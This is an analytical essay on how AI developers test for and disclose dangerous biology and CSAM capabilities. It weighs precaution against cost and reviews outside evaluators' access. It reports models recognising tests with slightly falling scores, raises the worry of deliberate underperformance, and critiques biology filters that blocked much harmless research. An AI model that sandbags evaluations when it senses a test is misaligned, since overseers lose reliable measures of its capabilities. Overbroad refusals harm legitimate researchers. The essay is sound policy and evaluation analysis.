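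Anthropic and OpenAI worded their uncertainty differently. Anthropic said it had tried and failed to rule the danger out, which implies that better results could clear a later model. OpenAI said it didn't want to wait for proof, which leaves open how much evidence short of proof is enough. OpenAI soon gave the same precautionary rating to its next main model, the "thinking" version of GPT-5.

The Active Site trial, in which novices could use Claude Opus 4, later found no large benefit in the laboratory. The companies had to decide months before those results existed, and the trial was too small to show that their decisions were wrong. The results are still a reason to doubt that Opus 4 was far above its threshold.

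### What the companies assume and test in late 2026

Developers now mostly assume that their models can help novices. Anthropic treats several models as having reached CB-1 and now concentrates on CB-2. OpenAI's wording has become firmer. Earlier in 2026, it was still "treating" all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High. In November it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who reviews each new system card in detail. Scores had risen a great deal since 2025, which may justify the firmer word even without a laboratory trial of a 2026 model.

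Once a company assumes that a model has crossed the lower threshold, another high score on a virology test changes nothing. Written tests have therefore become less important, but companies still use them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in biology, still lists virology troubleshooting, questions on biological risk and a version of ProtocolQA without answer choices, along with newer tests such as predicting how a protein functions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biology tests into those for High, those for Critical and those that are only informational. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on "additional static evaluations", after a main assessment of roughly five pages. These tests could still help show that a smaller model is below the threshold, and they show whether a new model has fallen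 behind an old one.

Anthropic has also changed how it uses thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records a further change to the threshold for novel weapons. An overall assessment can take account of doubts that no test score would reflect. For instance, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But an overall assessment will also make it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has broken its own rule.

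#### Tests for the higher threshold

The most informative tests are now the ones that models haven't yet passed, and most of these involve experts or open-ended research. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists use the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

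- Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth one thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

If the teams used their full 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them seven or eight times as fast. But the estimate relies on people's opinions about what would have happened without the model, and there was no control group. Such opinions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The low feasibility scores are better evidence because graders were judging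 work that existed. Anthropic attributes part of the weakness to the model's poor sense of which ideas are new and which technical details matter.

Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but isn't convinced that this method would detect a dangerous model in advance, and complains that nobody has explained what higher number would have changed the answer. That complaint seems fair, because a feasibility score of 3 is much less reassuring if the threshold for concern is 4 than if it is 8.

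OpenAI has a similar gap. Turner reports that OpenAI wrote it had no "indicative threshold" yet for a worrying result on one test of GPT-6.2 Astra. In that test, the company Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. Another new test, EUREKA-Bench, requires the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It scores accuracy and novelty separately, on the theory that creativity in research could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get dangerous new ideas out of a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model struggles to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats.

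These tests depend on models doing their best. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and its scores on the tests for High fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about deliberate underperformance, though more as a general danger than because of these scores. The small fall could also be due to chance or a side effect of training the model for other things. Google's report has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN tests, so at least two of the three companies now take the possibility seriously.

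### What companies disclose about CSAM

The frameworks cover CBRN in detail but have nothing comparable on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The misuse chapter of Google's Gemini 4 report covers CBRN, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. Neither has a threshold for the ability to produce CSAM, so neither lists proxies for it or has a rule for doubtful results.

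Companies use CBRN thresholds to decide when to add costly safeguards that they would otherwise leave out. They don't need a threshold to decide whether to block CSAM, because producing it is illegal however capable the model is, so they mostly measure what a model will do when asked. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, reported how often the model avoided unsafe answers in a category for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe answers for users under 18, but it covers protecting young users, not the model's ability to produce abuse images.

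But capability still matters for CSAM, because safeguards sometimes fail. If a filter misses one request in a thousand, those misses do a lot of harm when the image model can combine the relevant concepts and little when it can't. Companies disclose far less about this capability than about biological ones. Readers can find out roughly how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with a virologist, but for most of the image generators that Kale and colleagues checked, they can't find out whether anyone ran a proxy test for CSAM.

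Secrecy doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI published the overall verdict from its experts' search for new biological threats but withheld the details, saying that publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. Companies could disclose a CSAM proxy test in the same way.

### The cost of each kind of error

Suppose a company is unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *H* the harm to expect from releasing such a model without restrictions, and *s* the share of that harm that the restrictions would prevent. Let *C* be the cost of the restrictions, which lawful users pay whether or not the model is dangerous. Restricting the model is worthwhile if

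*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*s* × *H*)

The table shows how sure the company would have to be before it acted.

| Harm compared with cost (*H* / *C*) | If restrictions prevent all the harm | If they prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1% |

When the possible harm is 20 times the cost of restrictions, a company should restrict even a model with an 11% chance of being dangerous. That was the chance left in the earlier invented example after a model failed a well-run rule-out test. When the harm is only twice the cost, the company needs strong evidence before it acts. Much of the argument about precaution is therefore about *H* and *C*, which proxy tests don't measure.

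#### The case for precaution

*Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), supports OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent. NTI is a nonprofit that works to reduce the risk of nuclear and biological catastrophe. The paper describes two dangers: AI could teach beginners to make or use dangerous biological materials, and it could make known threats easier for experts to produce. It also cites OpenAI's finding that an attacker would probably need to keep asking questions for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice and intervene.

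That finding also matters for the burden on users, because a company that can spot a suspicious pattern over several weeks doesn't need to block every question that might be part of one. But monitoring requires users of Claude Fable 5 to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which may be unacceptable to a laboratory with confidential research.

Another argument for caution is that a company can undo it if it proves excessive, whereas nobody can reverse an epidemic. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

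#### The case against it

The size of that cut also supports the critics, because it suggests that most of the original blocks had stopped harmless work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, had called the range of biology questions that Fable passed to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. After the change, Anthropic kept its restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, whose researchers include people who develop vaccines and treatments for poisoning.

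An anonymous biologist objects more broadly in *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), arguing that all technology has good and bad uses, so Anthropic should have to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm to benefit. The essay accuses the company of spreading fear based on poor public research and warns that government regulation of AI in biology would block legitimate questions. Peppin and colleagues also doubt the evidence.

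The critics are right that the damage to science should be measured, although a company can count only the questions it blocks, not the experiments people abandoned or the treatments that were delayed as a result. Their demand for a demonstration of the danger is harder to accept, because the only conclusive demonstration would be the harm itself. Neither side could meet the full burden of proof, so placing it entirely on the company would rule out any restriction, and placing it entirely on the critics would make every restriction permanent.

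GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, thinks it remains unclear what rising benchmark scores mean for society. Its paper *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes that evaluators make the argument more concrete by converting the scores into risk assessments that draw on national security expertise and include numerical estimates. The paper reports a middle value for such estimates and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The estimates would still be expert opinion, but someone who thought *H* was too high could say by how much.

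#### Reducing both errors

A more precise filter can block fewer scientists without letting more attackers through. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures both errors by giving a model harmless and high-risk biology questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of the harmless questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%.

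The companies also give some customers fewer restrictions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI offers trust-based access to its biology model. This eases the restrictions for established laboratories, but probably does less for students, independent researchers and small companies that can't easily prove who they are. The companies also have to judge people as well as models, and a trusted person with bad intentions would face fewer obstacles.

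### What outside evaluators can verify

Outside evaluators can check scores and safeguards when a developer gives them enough access. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered early findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several versions of the model with different safeguards.

With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of test requests for help getting round DNA suppliers' safety checks, while earlier models had refused all of them. In response to SecureBio's report, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The filters blocked these requests in every version with full safeguards, so customers were not exposed in the meantime. But users sometimes find ways round filters, and a company may turn them off for trusted customers, so the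 model's own refusals are a useful second barrier.

SecureBio's results also support OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra showed no sudden jump in biological ability. The model improved a little on two of SecureBio's written tests of virology and pathogens and did worse on two others, which covered molecular biology and advanced biology. Its score for evading DNA suppliers' checks fell from 72.8% to 69.8%. An outsider without SecureBio's access could not have checked OpenAI's claim.

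This kind of access is limited because the developer chooses whom to invite, which versions to provide and when, and because less than three weeks is too short for a trial in which novices learn laboratory work. SecureBio publishes a review of its own work against AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments, to make its independence easier to judge. Google's report also has a section on independent testing for CBRN. In an outside review of Anthropic's CB-2 decision, MCNAIR noted that, as far as it knew, the newest automated test for that threshold dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5.1 came out.

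Outsiders see the least detail about the most sensitive evidence. OpenAI shared only the overall verdict from the two experts' search for new biological threats outside the testing group, so outsiders can't tell how long the experts worked or how hard they pushed the model. Anthropic's August risk report includes rules on what the company may redact and how it reviews such reports. An independent reader with access to the redacted parts could check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, but not whether an actual attacker would succeed.
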